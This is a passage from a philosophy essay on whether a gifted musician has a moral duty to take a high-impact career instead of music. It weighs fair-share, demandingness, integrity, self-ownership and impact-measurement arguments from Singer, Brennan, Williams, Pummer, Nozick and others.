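With this change, the fair-share view is more convincing about careers than about ponds. Mara might have to leave music for forty years because thousands of other capable people won't give any time or money. That is a much heavier burden than a second trip into the water, so she has a much stronger complaint. The complaint doesn't settle the matter, because her work might save many lives, and the people who would die aren't responsible for anyone else's refusal. But on this version, she could still have a good reason not to give up her vocation, though she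 would have to give money whenever the sacrifice was small, however much she had already given.

A defender of the original principle might instead say that rescuing someone in front of you is a separate duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a person who passes a drowning child on the way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. Many people think he should stop for the child, which is hard to explain if rescue is only one way of doing good. On this view, Jane must save both children, but her share of the world's longer-term problems stays the same. But a defender who takes this view can no longer argue directly from the pond case to the malaria programme.

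### Giving by earning

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2025), in *Beneficence Beyond Charity*, argues that ordinary work already meets some, and perhaps all, of the duty to help others. He claims that someone in a typical job is helping strangers all day, and that most people "already give by earning". He doesn't say how large the duty is.

Brennan imagines a genie who can donate $100 to a charity or volunteer there for an hour, either of which will do $120 of good for others. Or he can work in a factory for an hour and do $150 of good. If all you care about is helping people as much as possible, you should choose the factory. Brennan then adds that the factory pays the genie $140, which he gives to you. The work is no less helpful because you gain from it. Finally, the genie gives you his powers, and you discover that you already had them, because anyone can donate, volunteer or do productive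 work for pay.

Brennan distinguishes helping people from intending to help them. A superhero who rescues people only for fame still helps them. Sacrifice is also different from helping, since a woman who burns her savings to show how much she cares has helped nobody.

Brennan uses profit to argue that paid work usually helps others. In a competitive market without subsidies or serious side effects, a firm makes a profit only if it turns its materials and labour into something people value more. Suppose he smashed fifty MacBooks and spent fifty hours making a bust of Steve Jobs from the pieces. If he couldn't sell it for more than the computers and his time were worth, he would know from the loss that he had destroyed value. Charities don't face this test because donors pay for help that other people receive, so a charity can survive by pleasing donors while doing little good. Brennan thinks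 that anyone who has earned $2 million over a lifetime has already done more than $2 million of good for others.

What customers pay for a worker's labour offsets part of the good it does them. If they value an hour of factory work at $150 and pay $140 for it, they are only $10 better off. Brennan compares unspent wages to an uncashed cheque, since the worker has helped others but hasn't yet claimed any goods in return. By the same reasoning, a worker who spends her wages claims those goods, and one who donates them lets someone else claim them. Brennan also counts a wider benefit, because people who specialise make it possible for others to specialise, and everyone becomes more productive. But no one worker can take credit for more than a tiny part of that benefit.

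Prices also leave out some harms. A plant might make goods worth $150 an hour more than they cost to produce, while causing asthma that does $200 an hour of harm to its neighbours. Brennan allows for such cases. In a companion article, *Entrepreneurship*, David Schmidtz (2025) says that trade makes some people better off and nobody worse off only when the traders bear all its costs. Following the economist William Baumol, he adds that enterprise can be productive, unproductive or destructive, depending largely on what the rules reward. So a salary alone doesn't show that a worker has done more good than harm.

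Even without hidden harms, markets give more weight to people with more money. Brennan admits that selling a hamburger to a starving person for ten cents' profit may do more good than selling a gourmet one to a rich diner for ten dollars' profit. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a $150 benefit to someone living on $200,000 a year adds about as much welfare as giving 75 cents to someone living on $1,000.

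This matters for Mara because the argument from profit can reverse the link between resources and duty. *Why It's OK to Want to Be Rich*, an earlier book by Brennan, argues that, in general, the more money people make, the more they already do for others. If pay were a good measure of how much people help others, Mara would help more than three times as much at the trading firm as at the malaria programme, even if she donated nothing. The people with the greatest earning power would then find it easiest to meet the duty. But donors pay for the malaria programme, and the children it protects could never bid for her time, so her salary there is a poor measure of what her work is worth to them.

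Mara's work may also make much less difference than her salary suggests if the trading firm would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. Brennan could reply that she has still done her part, just as a lifeguard who saves a swimmer has done his duty even if a colleague would have got there a few seconds later. That reply is fair if the duty is to contribute to a common task. But if the duty is to make others better off than they would otherwise have been, she can't count good that would have happened without her.

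Chappell, in *Counting Costless Beneficence*, accepts that ordinary work may do far more good than people realise, and thinks nobody should choose to do less good just to make it more deliberate. But he denies that doing good incidentally excuses anyone from doing more. He thinks people ought to do at least as much good as they can without an undue burden. A person who has only done what she wanted hasn't taken on a burden yet, so she has little reason to complain about being required to make a little effort.

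Brennan measures what a person owes by the good she does, while Chappell measures it by her effort or sacrifice. A surgeon who loves her work and spends everything she earns may have met her whole duty by the age of forty on Brennan's measure and none of it on Chappell's. Murphy's sandbag example doesn't show which measure is right, because every neighbour finds the work equally hard. In real careers, the choice matters most for talented people, who can often do a great deal of good with little sacrifice. Mara's playing might give pleasure to thousands of people, but it is also what she most wants to do. Brennan would count that pleasure towards what she owes, while Chappell would still expect her to help people with malaria if she could do so without much hardship.

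## The view that people may choose their own working lives

If Mara's duty is imperfect, or covers only a fair share, she may join the orchestra as long as she fulfills that duty in some other way. Many people think she has more freedom than that, and may choose music even if another career would do far more good, because it is her working life. The most familiar argument for this view is the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral view must be mistaken if it requires too much of people.

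### Whether a duty can ask too much

The strong version of Singer's principle would require Mara to give up music, along with nearly everything else she enjoys, for as long as she can prevent comparable suffering. The objection is that nobody has a duty to give up that much, so the strong version is false. Philosophers usually aim this argument at consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, on which the right act is always the one with the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it applies just as well to the view of W. D. Ross, who was not a consequentialist. Ross believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he thought that when none of these was at stake, people must do as much good as they can.

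On most subjects, it would be strange to reject a claim because it is too demanding. If a doctor tells a patient that only a year of painful treatment will save him, he can't reply that she must be wrong because a year of pain is too much to ask. *Care and demandingness*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, draws this contrast between morality and questions of fact or prudence. It argues that the more being moral resembles caring about things in general, the less reason we have to expect a limit on what morality can require. One possible answer is that duties differ from diagnoses because other people may hold us to them. The philosopher Stephen Darwall understands the objection as a worry that consequentialism requires more than people can reasonably demand of one another.

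Another reply is that extreme demands are an appropriate response to the state of the world, not a sign of a flawed theory. Ashford argues this in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003), and in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000) she had called the state of the world "a constant emergency situation". She also argues that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which many people hoped would be less demanding than utilitarianism, is nearly as demanding in the current state of the world. Under contractualism, roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that utilitarianism would become considerably less demanding in a better world, but contractualism would not.

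This explains why the demand on Mara is so high, but it doesn't quite show that she has to meet it. Most people accept that an emergency can require someone to set aside their own plans for a week. They disagree about whether Mara must do the same for an emergency that lasts her whole career, and calling it an emergency doesn't settle that question.

Sobel argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that no one's basic reason for rejecting consequentialism can be that it demands too much. In Sobel's example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialists say that Joe must give her a kidney, and their opponents reply that this is too much to ask of him. But a morality that lets Joe refuse also lets Sally die, and her loss is much bigger than his. If the size of the loss were what mattered,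 Sally would have the stronger complaint. The objection therefore works only for people who already believe that the losses a morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows others to suffer, and consequentialists deny this.

He considers the objection that consequentialism never lets up, and that people need at least an occasional weekend off from it. He answers that people who don't get help have no weekends off from their troubles either.

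The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the objection by saying that a duty makes demands only on the person who has it, so only the effects on that person bear on how demanding it is. That is a fair account of the word "demanding", but Sobel asks why that person's losses should matter more than other people's. In a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, he says that a successful objection would have to explain which losses count as especially demanding. Mara would lose less by leaving the orchestra than a child loses by dying of malaria, so she needs a reason other than the size of her loss why it counts in a way that the child's doesn't.

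Parr tries to make his career duty easier to accept by borrowing Cohen's distinction between failing in a duty and deserving blame for it. He thinks much of our hostility to demanding principles is really unease about what Cohen called "a persecuting attitude" towards people who fall short of them. That may well be true, and it gives Mara's friend a reason to go easy on her. But it doesn't help Mara, who is asking what she may do, not how others will treat her afterwards.

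Parr's other answer is that a fairly wide range of careers can satisfy the duty. This makes the duty bearable, but only because he defines it that way. He thinks a duty that ruled out only assassins and investment bankers would be pointless, and one that required the single best career would be too demanding. But he gives no independent reason for setting the requirement at any particular level between these.

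### Integrity

Some philosophers have tried to supply the missing reason by explaining what is special about a person's relation to her own life. Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George strongly opposes such weapons. But if he refuses the job, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly, so taking it would slow the work down.

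A utilitarian would count George's distress, find that the benefits outweigh it and tell him to take the job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Williams argued that George's opposition to these weapons is more than a satisfaction to be traded for others, and may be what his life is about. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice does the most good, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams called this "an attack on his integrity". He listed a career among the things people can be committed to in this way. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, attributes much of utilitarianism's present unpopularity among moral philosophers to this argument.

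Mara's position differs from George's, however. George thinks it would be wrong to take the job, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, not just that he may refuse it. Mara objects to nothing about the malaria programme, which would require her to give up a commitment but not to act against one. Her case would be closer to George's if she thought the trading firm did serious harm and somebody told her to join it anyway and give away her salary.

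Williams also didn't think integrity always wins. His other example is Jim, who must decide whether to shoot one captive so that a soldier won't shoot all twenty. Williams thought the utilitarian answer was probably right for Jim, though he complained that utilitarians reach it too easily. If the captives' lives can outweigh Jim's horror of killing, then the lives of forty children might outweigh Mara's love of music. Williams gave no rule for when a commitment must give way, but if he was right, Mara may not decide just by adding up the good and harm each choice would do.

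Ashford replies that a kind of integrity worth having would itself commit us to extremely demanding obligations in the world as it is, even on Williams's own account of morality. Mara presumably believes that children's lives matter a great deal. If so, living as though they didn't would also conflict with her convictions. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, a virtue-ethical reply to Ashford, denies that our duty to save a particular person in immediate danger shows that we have similarly heavy duties to humanity in general.

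An appeal to integrity also protects some people more than others. *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?*, a prize essay by Lange, an Oxford graduate student, defends what he calls career conservatism. He borrows Cohen's idea that we have reason to keep some things even when we could replace them with better ones. A man who has written with the same fountain pen for fifteen years may reasonably refuse a better one. Lange thinks careers are like this, and that people who have built one may change it slowly instead of dropping it for something more useful.

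By this reasoning, a 50-year-old cellist has a much stronger claim to stay in the orchestra than Mara has to join it at 24, though Mara might answer that she has been playing since she was seven. If career conservatism were the only thing that exempted people from a duty to do high-impact work, the duty would fall mainly on the young. One reader of the essay pointed out that trying to be a good person can also be a long-standing project, and Lange gives no reason why it should count for less.

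### Moral saints

In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) considers what kind of life is worth wanting. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. A person who spends all his time feeding the hungry and raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. None of these is necessary to a good life by itself, but a life with nothing of the kind seems to her "strangely barren".

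Wolf describes two sorts of saint. The Loving Saint gives up his fishing trips and his stereo gladly, which makes her suspect that he never really loved them. The Rational Saint still wants such things but denies himself, and she wonders whether he is driven by self-hatred or a fear of damnation. A would-be Olympic swimmer also gives up a lot, but Wolf argues that the swimmer has one desire that is stronger than her others. A saint instead judges all his other desires by his desire to be as good as possible, and allows himself only those that are useful. He could play the cello beautifully if that brought in donations, but he couldn't value it for its own sake as a separate part of a good life.

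Robert Adams (1984) replies in *Saints* that this picture is unfair to real saints. He says the people we first think of as saints were rarely dull, and that nearly everyone who dealt with them found them intensely interesting.

Even if Wolf is right, her argument applies only partly to Mara. Mara could work at the malaria programme without becoming a saint, since she could still play in an amateur quartet on Thursdays, read novels and be sarcastic about her colleagues. The argument counts against the strong version of Singer's principle, under which she would also have to justify the time she spends on the quartet, but much less against a duty that covers only her choice of job. It also leaves open whether Mara acts wrongly by joining the orchestra. Someone could hold that morality requires sainthood but that it is reasonable to live otherwise, and on that view Mara would still have a duty.

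### Extra weight for one's own interests

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler started from the fact that people care about their own projects far more than an impartial ranking would justify, because the projects are theirs. He thought morality should reflect this by permitting each of us to give our own interests extra weight, perhaps up to ten times the weight of anyone else's. Mara could still count everyone equally and take the malaria job if she wished.

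As Noggle found with his guitar lessons, a modest multiplier protects people less than it seems to. Suppose that leaving music would be as bad for Mara as losing five good years of life, and that her career at the malaria programme would save forty children who would each live for another fifty years, or 2,000 years in total. If Mara counted her own loss ten times, it would come to 50 years. She would have to count it 400 times before she could choose the orchestra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which the weight rises with the size of the loss, from five for a headache to twenty or thirty for the loss of one's legs or life. With a weight of thirty, Mara could refuse if her whole career would save up to three children, but not if it would save four.

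Shelly Kagan objected instead that the proposal permits too much. Mara might be competing with another cellist for the last place in the orchestra, and be able to get it by breaking his wrist. He would lose about as much as she would gain, so if she may give her own interests ten times as much weight as his, she may break it. Almost nobody believes that, so a defender of Scheffler's permission has to add a rule against harming people. Kagan challenges the defender to explain why Mara's interests are important enough to excuse her from saving people but do not permit her to injure someone.

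Adding a rule against harm would leave Mara free to play the cello, since her playing injures nobody. But the extra weight would then explain that freedom only when combined with a distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it, which is close to the assumption that Sobel found hidden in the demandingness objection. According to the encyclopedia, Kagan also doubted whether talk of the personal point of view explains the permission or only restates it in grander language.

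### Entitled to a life, but still obliged

All these philosophers assume that if Mara is entitled to a life of her own, her duty to help must stop short of taking it over. Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, denies this. He agrees that people are entitled to room for their own projects and relationships, but he thinks Singer's duty could be as demanding as it looks. If it is, he thinks affluent people have a legitimate complaint, because they are victims of what he calls "domination by duty".

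He takes his model from Michael Walzer's account of unjust war. When one country invades another, a man in the invaded country may have a duty to leave his home and family and fight. The invader has wronged him before he reaches the front, by putting him under a duty that takes over his life. He must still fight, even though the duty is unfair to him. If the unfairness removed the duty, it would be hard to say what this particular wrong was.

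Koltonski adds a case closer to Mara's. You are twenty, you plan to be a musician, and you become the only person who can look after a disabled sibling. In a state with few public services, which he calls Alabama, you may have to give up music for a steady, boring job that pays for the care. In a state like Norway, public programmes provide much of the care and you can probably still be a musician. He thinks Alabama wrongs you by leaving you to cope alone, but you still have to look after your sibling.

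His main opponent is the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who imagines a "nightmare scenario" in which you meet people who need rescuing wherever you go. Cullity thinks that even then you could permissibly save lives all morning and have a life of your own in the afternoon. He also asks us to suppose that a stranger needs the subway fare to reach an audition at Juilliard, the New York conservatory. If kindness requires you to pay it, a career in music can't be wrong, because nobody has a duty to help people do wrong. But if people must devote their lives to helping others, as Singer's argument seems to imply, a career in music usually is wrong. Cullity concludes that we should reject such a demanding duty.

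Koltonski replies that another way to help people get what it would now be wrong for them to have is to change their situation. If you are about to ruin your suit by rescuing somebody, I can do the rescue myself so that you may keep the suit clean. Similarly, other people's wish to be musicians gives us a reason to bring about a world in which nobody needs them to be anything else, but it needn't give us a reason to pay for the subway today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Richard Arneson's simpler answer that a pleasure remains good for the person who has it even if he was wrong to pursue it.

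Koltonski describes affluent people as fellow victims of world poverty. This may sound absurd, particularly to anyone who agrees with Pogge that affluent people help to cause that poverty. Koltonski answers that each of them bears only a very small part of the responsibility, while the resulting duty could fill a whole life.

He argues only that Singer's argument is compatible with respecting people's own lives, not that it is sound. I see nothing in Cullity's argument that refutes this claim.

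But his examples don't advance the argument. The soldier is defending his own country and the musician is caring for her own sibling, so someone who doubts that strangers have equally strong claims can accept both verdicts and still deny that Mara must leave the orchestra. And if Singer is right, Mara has a grievance on Koltonski's account but must still leave.

### When the more useful career is also better for the chooser

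Most of these arguments assume that Mara would lose something by helping. Pummer (2025) drops that assumption in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*. Suppose you could spend decades working as either a doctor or a musician. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays much more, so you would be better off overall as a doctor. You would also save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician. Pummer thinks it is still morally permissible to choose music.

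Bruno-Niño and Werner's Position to Benefit principle implies the opposite, since it requires people to take the more useful of two careers when they would lose little or nothing by it. Pummer also rejects Joe Horton's principle that people must spare others significant harm whenever they can do so without ending up worse off overall and without breaking any other moral rule.

Suppose you could become either a doctor or a musician. The lives you would save as a doctor give you a strong requiring reason to choose medicine, so you may choose music only if you have a permitting reason strong enough to justify not saving them. Usually, the harm you would suffer by helping provides such a reason. For example, you may decline to save a stranger from a falling boulder if you would lose your arms. But becoming a doctor would leave you better off, so you don't have a permitting reason of that kind.

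Pummer tests his explanations on two further cases. In one, a musician could spend two years setting up a company that greatly improves the delivery of medicine in poor countries. She wouldn't enjoy it, but she would make a lot of money, save many lives and then return to music. In the other, you can save someone in a collapsing building only by destroying your arms, and you would immediately receive robotic ones that work better. He thinks you may refuse in both cases, and he rules out five possible reasons why:

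- **Uncertainty.** You might doubt that the reward will arrive. But the cases stipulate that it will, and the musician may refuse even when the odds are very good.
- **Difficulty.** Helping might be psychologically hard. If you accidentally swallowed a drug that made it easy, you could still refuse.
- **Burdens.** Two years of dull work are bad in themselves, even if the pay makes up for them. But you could refuse even if the burdens were tiny, as long as the choice made a big difference to how your life went.
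- **Projects.** Helping might interfere with the aims that give your life meaning. You could still refuse if it didn't.
- **Preferences.** You might simply prefer not to help. But merely preferring not to press a button doesn't entitle you to let the boulder crush someone.

Pummer accepts that we have requiring reasons to help distant strangers, even outside emergencies, although denying this would be another way to avoid the problem. He argues that if someone were drowning thousands of miles away and you could drop a lifebuoy beside him by pressing a button, you would have to press it. A second drowning man would give you a second reason. Pummer therefore accepts that people have strong reasons to help nearly all the time.

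Pummer denies that this leaves them with a duty nearly all the time, because the sacrifices a person makes over her whole life can strengthen her permission to refuse the next one. Giving up an hour to save a life is a small sacrifice, but hours add up to months and years, and somebody who gives a great many of them may sometimes keep an hour for herself even though a stranger will die. Pummer leaves open whether the sacrifices that count are the ones she will make or the ones she could make. The difference matters for a miser who could help all his life but never will. Pummer also thinks people may stop thinking about whom they could be helping, so they needn't constantly justify not helping.

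However, a lifetime of sacrifices can't fully explain why you may choose music over medicine. Suppose this choice were your only chance ever to help anyone. You would have no other sacrifices to point to, but Pummer thinks you could still choose music.

### The Feature Choice View

Pummer's own explanation, which he calls the Feature Choice View, is that people have a permitting reason to choose between ways their lives might go when those lives would contain different things worth valuing. For example, a career in music offers artistic creativity, and one in medicine offers wealth. You may choose either career, even if the other would leave you better off.

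The strength of the permission depends partly on how different the valuable features are, in kind and in amount. Music and medicine differ greatly in kind, and a career contains decades of whichever you choose. An hour of violin practice differs just as much in kind from an hour of studying physiology, but only an hour is at stake. Careers as a violinist and a violist differ little in kind, however long they last. The permission's strength also depends on how much you favour what you choose, which can range from barely responding to it to making it a central project of your life.

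How much the careers differ matters more than how strongly you favour one of them. Even a slight preference for music gives you a strong permission to choose it if the careers are different enough, but no preference is strong enough if they are nearly the same. This is why a man may not let a child drown to keep his shoes clean, even if he cares passionately about clean shoes.

The clearest limit on the freedom to choose your own career comes from Pummer's case about tinted glasses. Suppose you can spend your career wearing red-tinted glasses or spend an otherwise identical one wearing green-tinted glasses, and you don't care which. You would save many lives in the green career and none in the red one. Pummer thinks you have no significant permission to choose red, even though decades of your life are at stake, because the two lives offer nearly the same things. If all your chances to help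 were like this, you would have to help every time, so he rejects the idea that morality must guarantee everyone a fixed amount of freedom.

The permission also applies mainly to choices about one's own life. Suppose you are driving to an interview that would start your career in music, and you could save a life by donating $1, but only if you slowed down and missed the interview. If you missed it, you would go into medicine, which would be better for you, though you mildly prefer music. Pummer thinks you may drive on. But he thinks you would have to donate if you were driving a bus and the interview were for a passenger you had never met, who also mildly preferred music.

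He takes his view to support Cholbi's claim that choices like whom to marry and what career to pursue are exempt from any demand to do the most good. His view doesn't need Cholbi's awkward distinction between careers and jobs, because it depends on how different the options are, not on what we call them. It also helps him answer Berkey, who argued that his earlier principles about effective giving would require Mara to take the malaria job if she would be almost as happy there. Mara can reply that a life in music and a life in public health offer very different things. She couldn't say this about two similar charity jobs, so it might still be wrong for her to choose the much less useful one.

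The view's weakness is that it permits so much. Almost any two real careers differ in more than the colour of the glasses. A consultant can point to high pay, travel and clever colleagues, which are all worth having, and he needs only a slight preference for them to justify his choice. Pummer mentions an "elitist" version in which the permission is stronger when the features have more objective value, which would give a cellist a stronger permission than a consultant, but he doesn't insist on it.

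Pummer also doesn't say how many lives would have to be at stake before choosing music stopped being permissible. The reasons for choosing medicine grow with each person a doctor would save, while the difference between medicine and music stays the same. Someone might agree that you may choose music when medicine would save thirty people, but not when it would save thirty thousand. Followers of Singer would probably reject the choice even at thirty, and Pummer has little to offer them except the judgement that choosing music seems permissible.

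### What wealth changes

Pummer doesn't discuss whether rich people have less freedom than others to choose their work, but his view seems to imply that they have just as much. If the permission to turn down high-impact work depended on how much a person would sacrifice by doing it, the permission would weaken as the person's resources grew. Mara's orchestra colleague with the $5 million inheritance could take any salary, or none, without hardship, so he couldn't give lack of money as a reason to avoid useful work, though a cellist with student debts might be able to. But Pummer bases the permission on the difference between kinds of life, and playing Brahms differs from planning mosquito-net deliveries by just as much for the heir as for the cellist in debt.

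The same reasoning gives him much less freedom over his money. If he gave away $100,000, his life would be almost the same, so he could hardly claim that keeping the money gave him a different kind of life. People with more resources might therefore have to donate far more than others, without having any greater obligation to do high-impact work. That would fit Carnegie's view of surplus wealth better than Care's view of careers.

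Two things could still narrow the heir's freedom to choose his work. First, his wealth gives him options less drastic than leaving music for good. He could afford to spend two years at the malaria programme and then return to music, and his permission to refuse is weaker if the work would take two years of his career rather than forty. Second, he may have done little for anyone so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who has repeatedly and wrongly favoured himself has a weaker permission to do so again, and that retired people who feel they should "give back" may be responding to this.

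Pummer concedes that people might have a duty to help after all if helping would make them very much better off, and this concession affects rich and poor differently. If setting up the medicine company would make the musician not only rich but also much happier and healthier, with many deep friendships, she might have to do it. But Pummer thinks that someone whose sole passion is music, and who could never return to it, may refuse however much better off she would be.

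For a poor musician, the money alone might be a gain of that size, because it could bring security, better health and a home, all of which the heir already has. If extra money does little for people who have plenty, a well-paid and useful job is less likely to benefit the heir enough to restore the duty. In that respect he would be freer to refuse such work than someone who needed the pay, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that those with more owe more.

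## The view that no one must serve another person's idea of benefit

Suppose Mara's colleague with the $5 million inheritance would hardly mind leaving the orchestra. He might still turn down the malaria programme, saying that other people decided what counts as doing good and he never agreed with them. This complaint doesn't depend on how much he would lose. He could mean that his labour belongs to him, or that the people who rank jobs by impact leave out much of what matters. He could also mean that the people he would help may have their own ideas about what would benefit them, or that private citizens shouldn't decide such things at all.

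### Self-ownership

Libertarians such as Nozick hold that each of us owns ourselves, with much the same rights over our bodies and labour as an owner has over a thing. In the preface to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick concludes that the state may not force some citizens to help others. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reprints a passage in which he uses the same idea to argue against taxes. He compares a man who works extra hours to buy more than he needs with a man who prefers free time, and asks how the state can take the first man's goods to serve the needy if it may not take the second man's leisure.

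Someone who thinks taxes are legitimate could reverse this argument and conclude that the state has some claim on people's time, as it does with jury service. Or they could deny that the two cases are alike, because a tax on wages lets Mara decide which job to take and how hard to work, whereas an order to spend her Saturdays at the malaria programme would not.

Either way, the argument is about force. Nozick says he is excluding only coercive ways of getting people to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his minimal state as one that doesn't use its power to make people moral, so they can behave badly in many ways without breaking the law. Nobody may force a man to be faithful to his wife, but it can still be wrong for him to cheat on her. If Mara has a duty to leave the orchestra, it could also be one that nobody may force her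 to fulfill.

Jan Narveson, another libertarian philosopher, goes further. In *Is world poverty a moral problem for the wealthy?* (2004), he holds that the rich have usually not violated anyone's rights by being richer, and that market incomes reflect the value of what people produce rather than how good they are. He accepts that people owe compensation for harm they do, but he thinks sympathy for the needy is a matter for voluntary charity and that we have no general duty to help people we haven't wronged.

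Part of this disagreement is about words. Narveson tends to use "morality" for the rules that society may compel people to follow. If a duty is by definition something that others may enforce, then Mara has no duty to help if nobody may force her to. But most people also use "duty" for things that are wrong to omit even though nobody may enforce them, and Singer and Care had this kind of duty in mind. The rest of the disagreement is substantive, because anyone who denies all duties to help strangers has to say that a man does nothing wrong when he watches a child drown in a shallow pond to keep his trousers dry.

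John Arthur, the critic to whom Singer made a concession, defended a milder view. In a passage that the philosophers LaFollette and May quote, he wrote that "each of us has only one life" and that it is uniquely valuable to the person living it. He inferred that people may give their own interests special weight when deciding whether to help the starving. On his view, Mara's claim to her own life is one consideration among others, and a large enough need might outweigh it.

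### Forcing people into useful work

The idea that society has a claim on talented people's work also alarms many people who reject libertarianism. Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who wanted a society to share its resources equally, called the danger "the slavery of the talented". He imagined counting people's abilities among the resources to be shared. Everyone would then own part of Mara's ability to earn $200,000, and she would have to buy her free time back from them. If she owed $70,000 a year for it, she couldn't join the orchestra, because her $45,000 salary there wouldn't cover the bill. Her talent would leave her less free than a musician who was bad at mathematics. Dworkin therefore preferred taxes modelled on the insurance people would have bought against having little earning power.

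His example shows a risk of basing a duty on what people could earn. Mara couldn't reduce what she owes by choosing the orchestra, but the duty might prevent her from choosing it at all. A moral duty, unlike a fixed bill, can avoid this result by making an exception when someone would lose too much.

Rawls included free choice of occupation among the basic things that a just society secures for its citizens. Lucas Stanczyk, the philosopher who would require doctors to serve for a time where they are needed, questions how far this freedom goes. Berkey (2026), in *Productive Justice*, explains Stanczyk's argument, which starts from three claims that many liberals accept:

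- Nobody acts unjustly by choosing one legal job over another.
- The state may not assign people to jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as it does when it conscripts soldiers.
- Justice requires a society to provide its members with more than basic liberties, including such things as basic medical care.

A poor rural district may lack medical care because no doctor wants to work there. If the doctors do nothing unjust by staying away, and the state may not send them, then nobody has failed to do what justice requires. It is then hard to see how the lack of care could be an injustice.

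Governments could pay doctors more to work there, but a poor country may be unable to match foreign salaries. A rich country may have more urgent uses for the money, and some reason not to widen the income gap between doctors and patients in its poorest districts. Perhaps, too, no salary would attract enough doctors.

Stanczyk defends compulsory service by giving up the second claim. He would also let the state restrict emigration. He doesn't think compulsory service violates anyone's free choice of occupation, because people who dislike the terms can enter another profession. In his doctoral dissertation, *From Each* (2012), he puts the general point more strongly, arguing that a just state may sometimes assign urgent jobs.

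Berkey again objects that this freedom could leave a country with too few doctors. Like Cohen, he would rather give up the first claim and accept that people can have a duty to do necessary work voluntarily. His best argument is that being forced to do something is worse than having a duty to do it, so someone who would let the state send doctors to the countryside has little reason to deny that doctors could have a duty to go.

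Narveson can escape the argument by rejecting the third claim. People who accept it must still work out who has to do the work, and Berkey thinks it implausible that everyone must do as much as they can. He suggests that contributing according to one's ability might mean working a fair share of the hours, or bearing a fair share of the burdens, where it would help most. People whom society has treated unjustly might owe less. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that the American "ghetto poor" don't wrong their fellow citizens by refusing to work while society denies them even minimally just conditions. Berkey suspects that if the disadvantaged owe less, people with unjust advantages may owe much more than most of us think.

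Some philosophers think that duties to help can also be enforceable. In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett (2022) discusses Jessica Flanigan's argument that they are not. She says that if you force a reluctant passer-by to pull a child out of a pond, you ought to pay for his dry-cleaning, which suggests that you violated his rights. Christian Barry and Emily McTernan reply that if he knew about the child and refused to help, he is more likely to owe you something for the trouble of forcing him. Even Flanigan agrees that you should force him, because a child's life matters more than the violation of his rights.

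Forcing Mara out of the orchestra would be much harder to justify than forcing a passer-by to carry out a rescue. A rescue takes a few minutes, and anyone can see whether the passer-by has done it. To enforce a career duty, officials would have to decide what Mara was capable of, how much she would mind and whether she was really trying, and then keep checking for decades. These are good reasons not to give them that power, even if she is acting wrongly.

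### What measures of impact leave out

Mara could agree that she owes others something and still object to how people measure it. To compare charities that do different kinds of good, GiveWell assigns "moral weights", numbers for how much one outcome matters relative to another. GiveWell (2020) valued preventing the death of a child under five from malaria 116.9 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The list also covered stillbirths, deaths from other causes and years of illness or disability. It had no number for hearing a Brahms symphony, understanding the early universe, worshipping God or looking after one's father.

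GiveWell wasn't claiming that these things are worthless, since it used the weights to choose between programmes that improve health and programmes that raise incomes. In a blog post, GiveWell said it was dissatisfied with covering only three primary outcomes, and that many people, including some of its staff, valued those outcomes very differently. But if Mara used such a list to rank her three job offers, the orchestra job would score zero however well she played.

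Market prices also miss some contributions. Berkey describes the view that people should contribute through whatever work commands the highest price, since this would do the most for society. Critics point out that, on this view, a person who spends ten years caring for a disabled child without pay has contributed nothing.

The plural-values objection is one of the main criticisms of Bregman's call to stop wasting talent. Oxford Political Review's *'Moral Ambition' Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* (2025) complains that he never explains what the "moral" in his title means. Most of the work he recommends would reduce extreme poverty, which the reviewer thinks is immensely important. But the reviewer finds no goal in the book beyond a minimal standard of living for everyone, and no account of what makes life worth living once people have it. The review also accuses Bregman of assuming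 that good things always support one another, so that nobody has to choose between them. People do face such choices, for example when they can only get aid to a dictator's subjects by cooperating with him.

The Catholic magazine Commonweal disagrees with Bregman's claim that people working for a good cause have a moral duty to win. The claim is attractive if the cause is getting medicine to sick children, but it fits less well with a nun who sits with the dying or a dissident who signs a protest knowing that it will fail, because they also value something other than results.

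The Oxford reviewer calls Bregman's basic argument compelling and agrees that the greater good should come before self-interest. The reviewer objects that Bregman gives no reasons to readers who don't already share this conviction, but doesn't conclude that talented people may do as they like.

Adding the missing goods to the list might not help Mara much. If her orchestra has 80 players and gives 60 concerts a year to audiences of 1,000, her share is 750 listeners' evenings a year. For these to matter as much as one child's life on GiveWell's scale, each evening would have to be worth as much as doubling a very poor person's consumption for about eight weeks. A music lover could believe that about a few concerts, but probably not about all of them.

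Mara might reject this calculation and say that music and survival are too different to compare. This is the strongest version of the objection, because if neither option is better, a duty to choose the better one doesn't tell her what to do. But if she applied this reasoning everywhere, it would also allow a cellist to finish the slow movement while a child drowns in the fountain outside, which almost nobody thinks is permissible.

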